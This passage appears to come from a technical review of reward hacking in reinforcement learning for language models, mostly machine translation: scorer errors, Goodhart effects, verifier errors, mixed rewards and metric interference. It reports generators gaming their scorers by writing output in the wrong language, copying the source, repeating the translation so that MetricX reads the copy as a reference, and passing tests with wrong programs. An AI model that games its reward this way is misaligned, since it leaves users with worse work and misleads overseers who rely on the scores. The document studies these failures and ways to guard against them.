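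Two experiments from 2026 trained models against imperfect scorers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two language models to score medical answers. With the weaker scorer, which agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time, performance on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the other, which agreed 92% of the time, performance was still improving at the end of training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks where a program can determine the exact reward, so it didn't need a stand-in for true quality. It trained a 4-billion-parameter generator on deliberately degraded checkers and scored every output with the exact checker. Training on a checker that erred on the generous side led to lower true reward than training on the exact one in every replication, and the difference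 was statistically significant in most of them.

### Which errors matter

A scorer can be wrong without lowering the quality of the outputs it selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a scorer that adds the same amount to every output's true score. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so selecting by its scores cannot reduce quality.

Random noise in the score doesn't make quality fall either, if the noise is independent of quality and well behaved. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and noise both follow normal distributions, quality rises by a fixed fraction of a point for each extra point of score. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the total variance, so if quality and noise have equal variances, quality rises half as much as the score.

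In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined how the effect of noise in a score depends on whether the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds t is 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs and average 1,500. A generator that produces them in 1% of its outputs raises its average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original generator. Producing rewards above a million in 0.001% of outputs also adds about 15, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. However strict the KL limit, some generator within it has a very high average reward even though nearly all its outputs are the same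 as before. If the chance of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, producing rewards above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that loosening the KL penalty instead raises quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They then tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for strings that one of the models overrates and found none worth exploiting under a KL penalty. Using the best string 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

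Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves to scoring errors that depend on quality, and they show that a slight dependence is enough. In their example, quality follows a normal distribution, and the scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores all go to middling outputs with large positive errors, so selecting only the highest-scoring outputs brings quality back to the average.

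In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways quality can change as optimization against a score increases: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. He and colleagues' runs with COMET-QE-DA showed all of these except a fall then a rise. Khalaf and colleagues state that best-of-n allows no other patterns, but this needs a further condition. For example, suppose outputs are good (worth 1) in the bottom half of the scorer's ranking and between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and bad (worth 0) elsewhere. Average quality then falls from 0.59 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 3, rises to 0.71 at n = 25 and falls back to 0.37 at n = 100.

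### How scorers acquire such errors

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces these errors to systematic mislabelling, misleading correlations and gaps in a scorer's training data.

To study mislabelling, researchers trained a scorer to recognise valid Sudoku grids from a million examples. They labelled 500 invalid grids, 0.05% of the total, as valid, and made these the only examples that ended in 7. The scorer was right on 99.3% of test examples, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7. A generator trained on its scores soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7. The generator's reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. Ordinary supervised training on the same data, errors included, produced 74.7% valid grids.

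A scorer can learn misleading correlations even from correct labels. For Chinese–English translation, Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on MQM annotations to predict whether each token was free of errors. Annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, presumably because an ellipsis is seldom the error in a sentence. During reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters, and BLEU fell from 23.1 to at most 21.0. In another run, also with a KL penalty, the generator overused "conduct", as in "have been able to conduct the evidence".

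One gap in BLEURT's training data is repetitive text. Only 0.02% of the translations in it repeat more than 40% of their three-token sequences. For long German sentences, BLEURT gave such repetitive translations an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with little repetition. Using BLEURT as the reward raised the test score from 63.9 to 65.5, while translations of long sentences became more and more repetitive.

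One remedy is to collect new human ratings of the generator's latest outputs and retrain the scorer, which Pang and colleagues call effective but expensive for translation. Gao and colleagues' formula supports the claim that it is effective. If a and b stay the same and training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the gold score is b·d·ln k higher than it would be with a single stage.

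### Quality estimation models

The pattern in the results above carries over to QE models, but the specific numbers do not. Gulcehre and colleagues saw the same rise and fall: human ratings of their translations peaked after one Grow step while the reward kept climbing. They had too few data points to fit a curve. QE models may also start at a disadvantage because they usually learn from other systems' translations, whereas Gao and colleagues' proxies learned from outputs of the same generator they later scored.

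Heavy-tailed reward errors are a smaller worry. Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards rule out the catastrophic case, and MetricX scores stay between −25 and 0. The training method can also limit the effect of extreme rewards. RAFT uses only the order of the scores, and in a GRPO group of eight no advantage can exceed 2.65. Neither limit stops a fault from spreading, because a wrong ranking is enough to reinforce it.

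Choosing a QE model by its average accuracy does not prevent its scores from rising while quality falls. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics both fit typical outputs but diverge from human preferences on rare ones. He cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict its usefulness in training better than its average does. He also faults reward model benchmarks for testing only whether a model picks the best output, not whether its scores are well calibrated.

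Replacing a specialised scorer with a large language model does not always improve scoring. On a benchmark for judging whether an article supports a summary, Gehrmann found that a metric trained for the task reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, while the best language model reached 0.50. Two of the strongest language models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, which suggests that the models rely on similar features. Adding a second model as a check may therefore help little. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that using more language models as judges can even make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the models miss the same errors.

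Gehrmann's advice is that the two fields should share methods without merging, because a few common benchmarks would soon become targets themselves.

### Rewards from tests

A test suite gives the same reward to a correct program and to a wrong one that passes. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct, 5% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. Sampling until a program passes gives a correct one 80% of the time, and allowing more attempts doesn't raise that figure. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a ceiling on two standard sets of programming problems. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. On a problem that the model cannot solve, more attempts only raise the chance that a wrong program passes.

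Training can raise or lower the share of passing programs that are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which that share grows. In the simplest case, the generator chooses among one correct program, one wrong program that passes and one that fails, with a separate parameter for each. The wrong program that passes then gains on the correct one only if it is already the more common of the two, because the policy gradient reinforces whichever passes more often.

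A real model uses the same parameters to generate all its programs, so a minority of wrong programs that pass the tests can grow. This happens if the changes that favour correct programs over failing ones favour these wrong programs even more. Training a model to pay closer attention to the visible tests might have this effect.

It is less clear whether stronger generators are safer. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that resampling cannot bring weaker models level with a sufficiently strong one, because a larger share of the weaker models' outputs that pass the tests are wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that stronger generators more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks. Both findings can be true if a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but its mistakes look more like correct answers.

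Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record cannot show whether a rising pass rate reflects real improvement. Rewards, probabilities and gradients would be identical whether the accepted programs were right or wrong, because the verifier responds to both in the same way. A KL penalty uses only the generator and the verifier, so it cannot guarantee fewer wrong programs without the loss of correct ones. That guarantee requires outside information about correctness. In their language model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some accepted answers reversed the decline.

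## Token-level and combined rewards in translation, 2024–2026

When the reward is a single score for a whole translation, it doesn't show which words the generator should change. And if the scorer overrates some kind of bad output, nothing else in the reward offsets the mistake. Since 2024, researchers have tried to fix the first problem by giving each word its own reward, and the second by adding together several scores with different weaknesses.

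### A reward for each word

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) takes its rewards from xCOMET, which marks the errors in a translation as minor, major or critical. A correct word gets a reward of 8, a word in a minor error 4, a word in a major error 2 and a word in a critical error 1. If the generator splits a word into several tokens, each token gets the word's full reward. PPO then computes a separate advantage for each token. Ramos and colleagues published a journal version in 2026.

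In the earlier example, "I don't speak Spanish" is a wrong translation of "Non parliamo italiano". If xCOMET marked "I" as a minor error and "Spanish" as a major one, the four words would receive rewards of 4, 8, 8 and 2. Training could then discourage "Spanish" without discouraging "don't speak".

The team compared this with using xCOMET's overall score as a single reward for the whole translation. All the models in the table had first gone through supervised fine-tuning. Tower is a language model specialised for translation.

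| Test set and generator | Reward | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2018, NLLB | none | 43.07 | 67.38 | 87.18 | 76.35 |
| | sentence | 43.09 | 67.34 | 87.18 | 76.72 |
| | word | 42.63 | 67.47 | 88.27 | 77.60 |
| English–French, NLLB | none | 45.63 | 67.59 | 86.01 | 74.41 |
| | sentence | 45.68 | 67.61 | 86.03 | 74.45 |
| | word | 46.58 | 60.07 | 87.17 | 75.58 |
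| English–German 2024, Tower | none | 45.14 | 63.30 | 72.18 | 69.18 |
| | sentence | 45.59 | 64.11 | 72.73 | 70.58 |
| | word | 46.92 | 65.63 | 74.66 | 71.80 |

Word-level rewards beat the sentence-level reward by about one BLEURT point in each case. BLEURT is better evidence than COMET, because COMET belongs to the same family as xCOMET. As a control, the team averaged the severity marks into one reward per translation, which worked about as well as xCOMET's overall score. The improvement therefore seems to come from attaching rewards to words rather than from extra information in the error marks.

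For English–French, chrF fell by 7.5 points while BLEU rose by about one, which is odd because the two scores usually move together. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training favoured token-level features over character-level accuracy. But chrF was close to 60 in every English–French run with word rewards from xCOMET, whether BLEU was 41 or 47, which may mean they computed chrF differently for these runs.

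### The choice of numbers

Five of those runs differed only in how many points each kind of error earned.

| Points | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET, English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| MQM weights reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
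| Chosen weights | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Chosen weights reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only the chosen weights beat the supervised model on COMET. Ramos and colleagues credit the gradual steps between severities, but the weights in the last row have equally gradual steps and gained nothing. Positive points don't explain the result either, since the reversed MQM weights are never negative and did worst. The team compared the weights on the same test set it used for its main English–French results, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of five sets.

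The weights also affect length. With the chosen weights, every extra word increases the total reward, even if it is a critical error, so Ramos and colleagues rely on clipping to keep long outputs from gaining too much. With the MQM weights, no word can increase the total, so an empty translation would get the highest possible total.

Word rewards did less well in human ratings than on automatic metrics. Two professional translators scored 200 English–German translations by NLLB from 0 to 100. Their average scores were 59.4 for the supervised model, 61.5 for word rewards, 62.2 for the sentence reward and 56.4 for a model trained on preference pairs selected with xCOMET. Reinforcement learning therefore improved on supervised training, but on these fairly short sentences word rewards had no advantage over a sentence reward, despite leading by a full COMET point.

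The team then tested longer texts, using Tower and 50 passages from each of several length groups. Training with word rewards gave an average score of 82.6, 2.3 points above training with the sentence reward, and the lead was larger for long passages. This would be expected if the difficulty is working out which words lowered the score, since a single score gives much less information about each word in a paragraph than in a six-word sentence.

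Word rewards make training slower, because xCOMET takes nearly 400 times as long per token as BLEU. They also cannot correct xCOMET's mistakes. An omission leaves no word in the translation to penalise, and if xCOMET wrongly gives a whole translation a high score, every word in it earns close to the full reward. Liu and colleagues found that xCOMET gave the Korean sentence that should have been Chinese a score of 97.9 out of 100.

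### TranslateGemma

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes training that combines word-level rewards with several sentence-level scores. TranslateGemma is a set of open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which Google built from its general model Gemma 3 and released in January 2026. Google first fine-tuned Gemma 3 on translations, then applied reinforcement learning with five rewards.

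| Reward | How it works | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX | predicts quality without a reference | whole output |
| AutoMQM | a version of Gemma trained on MQM ratings marks errors | words |
| chrF | compares characters with a machine-made reference | whole output |
| Naturalness rater | a prompted model marks phrases that a native speaker would not write | words |
| General reward model | covers reasoning, following instructions and multilingual ability | whole output |

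Google rescaled some of the scores to bring them into a similar range. It subtracted the MetricX error score from 5 and doubled chrF.

Google computes one advantage from the whole-output scores, gives it to every token, and then adds the advantages from the word-level scores. For example, suppose a translation is better than expected and has a whole-output advantage of 0.6, but AutoMQM marks one word as an error, with an advantage of −1.0. The wrong word ends up with −0.4 and becomes less likely, while the other words keep 0.6 and become more likely. GRPO with a single score would have made the wrong word more likely too. Finally, Google normalises the combined advantages over the batch.

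This mixture should catch several faults that a QE model alone might reward. chrF should expose output in the wrong language, and the naturalness rater should penalise fluent nonsense. But the scorers are not independent. The naturalness rater is the model that reinforcement learning starts from, so it may fail to penalise the generator's faults. The references for chrF came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, and were selected using MetricX.

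Google used MetricX to choose both the source passages and the translations in this data. It sampled a million source passages per language pair and translated each twice, once with the model's default decoding and once by random sampling. It kept the passages where the random sample's MetricX score improved most on the default translation's. It then generated 128 translations of each remaining passage and kept the one with the best MetricX score. MetricX also served as a reward and as one of the two metrics used to evaluate the result.

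Averaged over 55 language pairs, the 27-billion-parameter model's MetricX error score was 3.09, down from 4.04 for Gemma 3. COMET, which was not used as a reward, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. Google also had professional translators mark errors in ten language pairs. The table sorts these pairs by the change in the 27B model's MQM total; lower totals are better.

| Language pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | Change | TranslateGemma 12B |
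|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | −1.7 | 15.8 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | −1.6 | 4.6 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | −1.1 | 8.4 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | −1.0 | 5.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | −1.0 | 8.5 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | −0.7 | 4.6 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | +0.1 | 3.2 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | +0.1 | 11.4 |
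| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | +1.8 | 15.7 |

The large TranslateGemma did better than Gemma 3 in seven language pairs, about the same in the two with German as the target, and worse in Japanese–English. Google traced this loss to mistranslated names, though other kinds of error had become less common. Amrhein and Sennrich had found in 2022 that COMET penalised wrong names too lightly, and combining five rewards did not prevent name errors in TranslateGemma.

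These ratings confirm that the 27B model improved, but they also show that the automatic scores can be misleading. The 12B TranslateGemma scored better than the 27B Gemma 3 on both MetricX (3.60 against 4.04, where lower is better) and COMET (83.5 against 83.1). But the translators found fewer errors in the 12B model's output in only two of the ten language pairs, and more in seven. For English–German, Google reports a fall in MetricX errors from 1.63 to 1.19, while the translators saw no improvement from the 27B model. The automatic and human tests used different texts and mostly different languages, which may account for part of the disagreement.

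It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. The comparison is between Gemma 3 and the finished model, and no ablation separates the effect of the five rewards from that of the earlier fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used selected output from Gemini, a stronger model, and copying it could account for much of the gain.

### A QE reward without any checks

Liu and colleagues included the missing kind of comparison when they published the WALAR method in March 2026. They trained the same generator with a QE reward alone, then added one check at a time.

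WALAR trains on untranslated text. The team took news sentences in 22 languages and had the generator translate them in 1,016 directions, with 250 sentences for each. They left out directions in which the generator was already good or very poor, as measured by spBLEU, a version of BLEU that tokenizes all languages the same way. The reward was MetricX without a reference, and the main generator was LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter model for about 100 languages.

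With MetricX as the only reward, the share of output in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%, even though all the runs used a KL penalty. This happened because MetricX can give output in the wrong language a nearly perfect score. When asked for a German translation of a French sentence, one model paraphrased it in French, and MetricX scored the paraphrase −0.37, where 0 is perfect. An Italian translation of the same sentence got −0.35. Liu and colleagues report that MetricX gives a perfect score to an exact copy of the source.

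A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learned a different exploit. In every output, it wrote its translation, added the words "Chinese translation:" and then repeated the translation. The larger models never did this. MetricX takes its input as one joined piece of text, with or without a reference, so the second copy fell where a reference would normally be. MetricX apparently treated the copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly.

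### Checking the language and the words

WALAR adds two checks. As in RAFT+, a language detector rejects any output in the wrong language. Because generators sometimes mix languages within a sentence, a second tool first masks the words that belong to another language. The other check, *word alignment*, tests whether each word of the source has a counterpart in the translation and vice versa. Two words form a pair if their representations in a multilingual encoder are similar enough in both directions. With k pairs, m words in the source and n in the translation, the alignment score is

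F = 2k ÷ (m + n)

and the whole reward is

−25 if the language is wrong, otherwise MetricX + 20 · F

Output in the wrong language therefore loses as many points as a translation with MetricX's lowest score. If a ten-word source has a ten-word translation with nine word pairs, F is 0.9 and adds 18 points. Appending ten invented words lowers F to 0.6, which adds only 12 points. This six-point loss is much larger than the MetricX penalty might be. In one example, a Spanish translation with an entire invented sentence about treating tuberculosis scored −3.11 on MetricX.

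The two checks depend on each other. A word copied from the source matches itself perfectly, so alignment alone would reward copying. WALAR computes F after masking foreign words, so copied words add nothing to F if the tool finds them.

The next table shows how each part affected LLaMAX's results. The spBLEU and xCOMET scores are averages over translation into and out of seven languages. For xCOMET, output in the wrong language scores zero.

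| Reward | Wrong language | Tokens per translation | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.67% | 83 | 17.3 | 67.6 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| MetricX, language and alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The language check ended the collapse, but xCOMET was 4 points higher than for the original model and spBLEU 4 points lower. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in spBLEU to added content. The average length doesn't fully support this explanation, since the original model's output was even longer. Adding word alignment brought the length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU by more than 6 points. Liu and colleagues write that the full reward was best on both metrics, but its xCOMET score was 0.6 points lower than that of the version without alignment.

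The team tested several weights for the alignment score and chose 20. As the weight rose from 0 to 20, spBLEU improved from 12.9 to 19.7, while xCOMET fell from 73.6 to 72.5. At 25, both were lower than at 20. The team gave priority to spBLEU because training had optimised a learned metric and might have inflated scores on related metrics. This is reasonable, but it means the method did need some reference translations, to set the weight and to choose the language directions.

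In a blind comparison, native speakers preferred the model trained with the full reward to the original LLaMAX. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The gain extended to Azerbaijani even though it was not among the 22 source languages that the generator translated from during training. The speakers did not judge the version without word alignment, so the evidence for including word alignment comes only from spBLEU and length.

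The team also sampled 32 translations per sentence and fine-tuned LLaMAX on the ones with the highest WALAR reward. This achieved about 70% of the spBLEU gain from reinforcement learning, reaching 18.8. The model trained with reinforcement learning still scored lower on spBLEU than NLLB, a much smaller translation model from 2022, which reached 24.3. On xCOMET, the two scored almost the same. NLLB had learned from human translations in many of these languages.

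The alignment formula may also reward repetition because, as Liu and colleagues print it, one source word can pair with several words of the translation. If a generator wrote a perfect ten-word translation twice and each source word paired with both copies, k would be 20 and F would be 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33, higher than for the translation written once. Repeating the translation, as the small model did, might then raise both parts of the reward. The larger models' output was close to the right length, so they did not exploit this, and the team reports no WALAR run with the small model.

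### Putting BLEU back into the reward

If human references are available, a word-overlap score is a simpler check. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, compared BLEU, CometKiwi and the sum of the two as rewards for GRPO. They trained the general language model Qwen2.5 on 13,130 sentence pairs, without a KL penalty. The model writes out some reasoning before the translation, and a mistake in the required format costs it a fixed reward of −3. Otherwise the reward is 1 plus the quality score. These are the English–Chinese results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

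| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| CometKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| Both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |

Training on BLEU alone lowered xCOMET slightly. For the 7-billion-parameter model translating from Chinese to English, it raised BLEU from 18.2 to 23.6 but lowered xCOMET and CometKiwi by nearly 3 points each. Training on the sum of BLEU and CometKiwi gave a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone, possibly because CometKiwi can distinguish samples with similar BLEU scores.

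Feng and colleagues rank their models by the average of the three metrics, and the model trained on the mixed reward came first. But two of those metrics were part of that reward. On xCOMET, the only metric that no model had trained on, the model trained on CometKiwi alone scored nearly 5 points higher than the mixed-reward model. However, xCOMET is related to CometKiwi, so it may favour the CometKiwi model. We therefore cannot tell from these scores which reward produced the better translations.

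Adding two scores also does not give them equal influence. GRPO compares the samples for one sentence, so the score that varies more among those samples largely determines the advantages. For example, BLEU and CometKiwi both range from 0 to 1, but if one translation scores 0.2 higher than another on BLEU and 0.02 lower on CometKiwi, it gets the higher combined reward.

In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on texts from law, medicine, novels and other fields. When they used a learned metric as the only quality reward, that score rose while BLEU fell rapidly. They found that the generator was writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source, a problem that a mixed reward is meant to prevent. Feng and colleagues had seen BLEU rise under CometKiwi alone, but their 3-billion-parameter model started from a BLEU score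 of only 16, so almost any improvement in translation would have raised it. Ye and colleagues started from a model that could already follow instructions.

The final reward adds BLEU to reference-based COMET, and both scores then rose together. BLEU penalises copying and vagueness because neither matches the reference, but it also penalises harmless synonyms, a long-standing fault of the metric. The reward also includes a deduction for repeated passages in the reasoning that the model writes before the translation, which had only a small effect on quality.

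Unlike Google, Ye and colleagues measured what reinforcement learning added to supervised fine-tuning. The average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi rose from 62.5 to 64.8 on familiar kinds of text and from 64.1 to 66.3 on others. But training had again optimised most of these scores, and human evaluation gives a reason to discount them. On familiar kinds of text, the team's 14-billion-parameter model averaged 66.6, ahead of two much larger general models, DeepSeek-V3 (66.2) and DeepSeek-R1 (65.4). Yet when three professional translators compared translations of 100 sentences between Chinese and English, they preferred DeepSeek-V3 to the trained model by 40.5% to 27.5%, and DeepSeek-R1 by 47% to 41%. They did prefer the trained model to a similarly sized version of Tower, by 54% to 30%.

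Ye and colleagues also read 150 of their model's worst translations. In some, the model had chosen the right word in its reasoning but used a different one in the translation. Both metrics score only the translation, so they cannot penalise the mismatch itself.

*PEGRL* combines CometKiwi with chrF++ in its reward, but its main change is to add an editing task. After translating a sentence, the generator receives the source and one of its own drafts, which it has to improve. The draft narrows the range of what the generator is likely to write, so the rewards vary less by chance and the estimate of the expected reward is steadier. The method gives the editing task extra weight, which biases training slightly but makes better use of each sample. It outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning in translation from English into Finnish, Turkish and Chinese. For Turkish, it came close to DeepSeek-V3.2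 on CometKiwi, but this is weak evidence of equal quality because CometKiwi is part of the reward.

### Retraining the scorer

All the mixtures so far keep their scorers fixed while the generator changes. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) updated the scorer instead. They work at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and wanted to translate colloquial subtitles. They trained a reward model to distinguish translations by GPT-4o, a strong general model, from those by the weaker generator they wanted to improve. The reward model was right 99.5% of the time.

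Despite this accuracy, the reward model did not work well for training. The reward kept rising, while GPT-4o's ratings of the translations first improved and then got worse. The generator had begun to add content that was not in the source. The reward model had learned to recognise only the original generator's weak translations, and the new translations had different faults.

RIVAL alternates between training the generator and the reward model. After each round of reinforcement learning, it collects fresh translations from the generator and retrains the reward model to distinguish them from the strong ones. It also keeps some older translations in the data so that the reward model can still detect earlier faults. Pang and colleagues had recommended collecting new human ratings at this point. RIVAL instead assumes that the strong translation is always better, so it needs no new ratings. This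 assumption limits what the generator can learn, because even if it surpassed GPT-4o, its translations would still be labelled as worse.

For subtitles, GPT-4o's average rating of the generator rose from 3.13 to 3.26 in the first round and 3.68 in the second, then fell to 3.53 in the third. The generator's CometKiwi score rose in all three rounds. Supervised training on GPT-4o's translations reached a rating of 3.46. GPT-4o may be a biased judge here, because it also wrote the translations used as the standard of quality.

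Li and colleagues blamed the drop on the reward model, which had been trained only to predict which translation was supposed to be better. They therefore trained it to predict BLEU as well. When they tested this on news and similar texts, English–Chinese BLEU rose in every round, from 31.5 to 39.4, and so did CometKiwi. They concluded that BLEU had stabilised the training. But they had also changed the texts, so the experiment does not show which change caused the improvement.

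The gains came with a decline in English–German translation, which tests on the trained languages would not show because that pair was not part of the training. Its BLEU score fell from 27.2 to 26.4, 25.7 and 25.3 over the three rounds, and its CometKiwi score also fell each time. Supervised training lowered BLEU more, to 22.2. LLaMAX, by contrast, improved on languages outside its training after WALAR, which covered a thousand language directions instead of two.

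### What a wrong name costs

The checks above are best at catching gross failures such as the wrong language or invented sentences. They are much less effective at catching a single wrong name or number in an otherwise sound translation. If a 20-word translation matches the reference except for one wrong name in the middle, its BLEU score falls from 1 to about 0.86. That is a substantial loss, but a correct synonym in the same place would lower the score by the same amount, so BLEU gives the generator no extra reward for getting names right.

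WALAR's alignment score falls from 1 to 0.95 if the wrong name no longer pairs with the right one, which lowers the reward by one point. A professional who counted the name as a major error would deduct five. WALAR may not deduct even that one point, because it accepts pairs with very low similarity, and two names in the same position could easily pass. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the original LLaMAX translated the businessman Siminoff's name from Chinese into French as "Westminster". After training, it produced "Siminov", which is much closer but still wrong.

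Word-level rewards are, in principle, better suited to such errors. Under the weights that Ramos and colleagues chose, a name marked as a major error earns 2 instead of 8, however long the text is. The penalty applies only if the scorer detects the error. TranslateGemma was trained with a word-level scorer that had learned from professional error marks, yet its Japanese–English translations of names still got worse. Google does not say whether the scorer missed these errors or the other four rewards outweighed its reward.

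## Judging a translation system that was trained on a metric

Google used MetricX to select TranslateGemma's training data, then as a reward, and then to evaluate the finished model. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term *metric interference* for this practice of building a system with a metric and then evaluating it with the same metric or a related one. They write an ordinary evaluation as

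score = M(x, h(x), r)

where M is the metric, x the source, h(x) the system's translation and r the reference. Under interference this becomes

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

because a metric M′ has helped to determine the translation. M′ may be M itself or a metric that makes similar errors.

A metric overrates some translations and underrates others, and many of these errors cancel over a large test set. The errors no longer cancel once a team has used the metric to pick the translations, because the overrated ones were more likely to be picked.

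Interference is *direct* if the metric is used to choose among a system's outputs at test time, and *indirect* if it is used to train the system, either to select training data or to supply the reward. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more.

### Choosing translations by MBR decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a common form of direct use. The system samples several translations of a sentence, and a metric compares each one with all the others, as if the others were references. The system then outputs the candidate with the highest average. Suppose it has sampled three translations of "Non parliamo italiano" and the metric gives these similarities:

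| Candidate | Compared with A | With B | With C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "We don't speak Italian" | – | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B: "We do not speak Italian" | 0.9 | – | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| C: "I don't speak Spanish" | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.45 |

MBR chooses A. The wrong translation loses because the other samples don't resemble it, so the method needs no human reference.

Now suppose the metric has a fault that adds 0.3 to C's score whatever it is compared with. C's average rises to 0.75 and MBR chooses C. If a researcher then evaluates the output with the same metric and a human reference, the fault adds 0.3 again and hides that C is a bad translation.

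Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 translations per sentence from a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower and tried several metrics for MBR. Their baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. These are the English–Chinese results:

| Output chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
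| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |

Translations scored highest on the metric used to select them. MBR with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48 and BLEURT by 0.34. With a COMET lead of more than one point, people normally prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high when COMET was also used to select the translations. The same pattern appeared with language models used as judges. For Chinese–English, selecting translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the Prometheus 2 rating from 3.54 to 4.06 and lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78.

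The fall in chrF does not prove that the translations got worse. When Freitag and colleagues chose translations with BLEURT in 2021, BLEU fell by five points, yet professional translators found fewer errors.

### Why a related metric is a poor check

To separate interference from real improvement, Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of improving on the 7-billion-parameter model's greedy output. When they used a model ten times as large, which involves no metric, COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they used MBR with COMET, the two scores did so for about 63% of sentences, and for roughly 33%, COMET rose and chrF fell.

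The two metrics therefore disagreed only somewhat more often under MBR, but nearly all the disagreements favoured COMET. These disagreements made up a third of the sentences, which was enough to move the two averages in opposite directions.

A common precaution is to train or select with one learned metric and evaluate with another. But MBR with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less than MBR with COMET did. In the table above, MBR with BLEURT lowered chrF by more than four points and COMET by only 0.16. The two metrics learned from similar data with similar architectures, and their scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.75, so when one overrates a translation, the other is likely to overrate it too. English–Chinese was also the only one of the four translation directions in which learned metrics gave conflicting results on whether MBR had helped. In the other three,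 checking COMET against BLEURT would not have revealed a problem.

The distortion also appeared when the team replaced chrF with human scores from WMT's 2024 task. The system that used MBR scored higher on COMET than its human scores justified.

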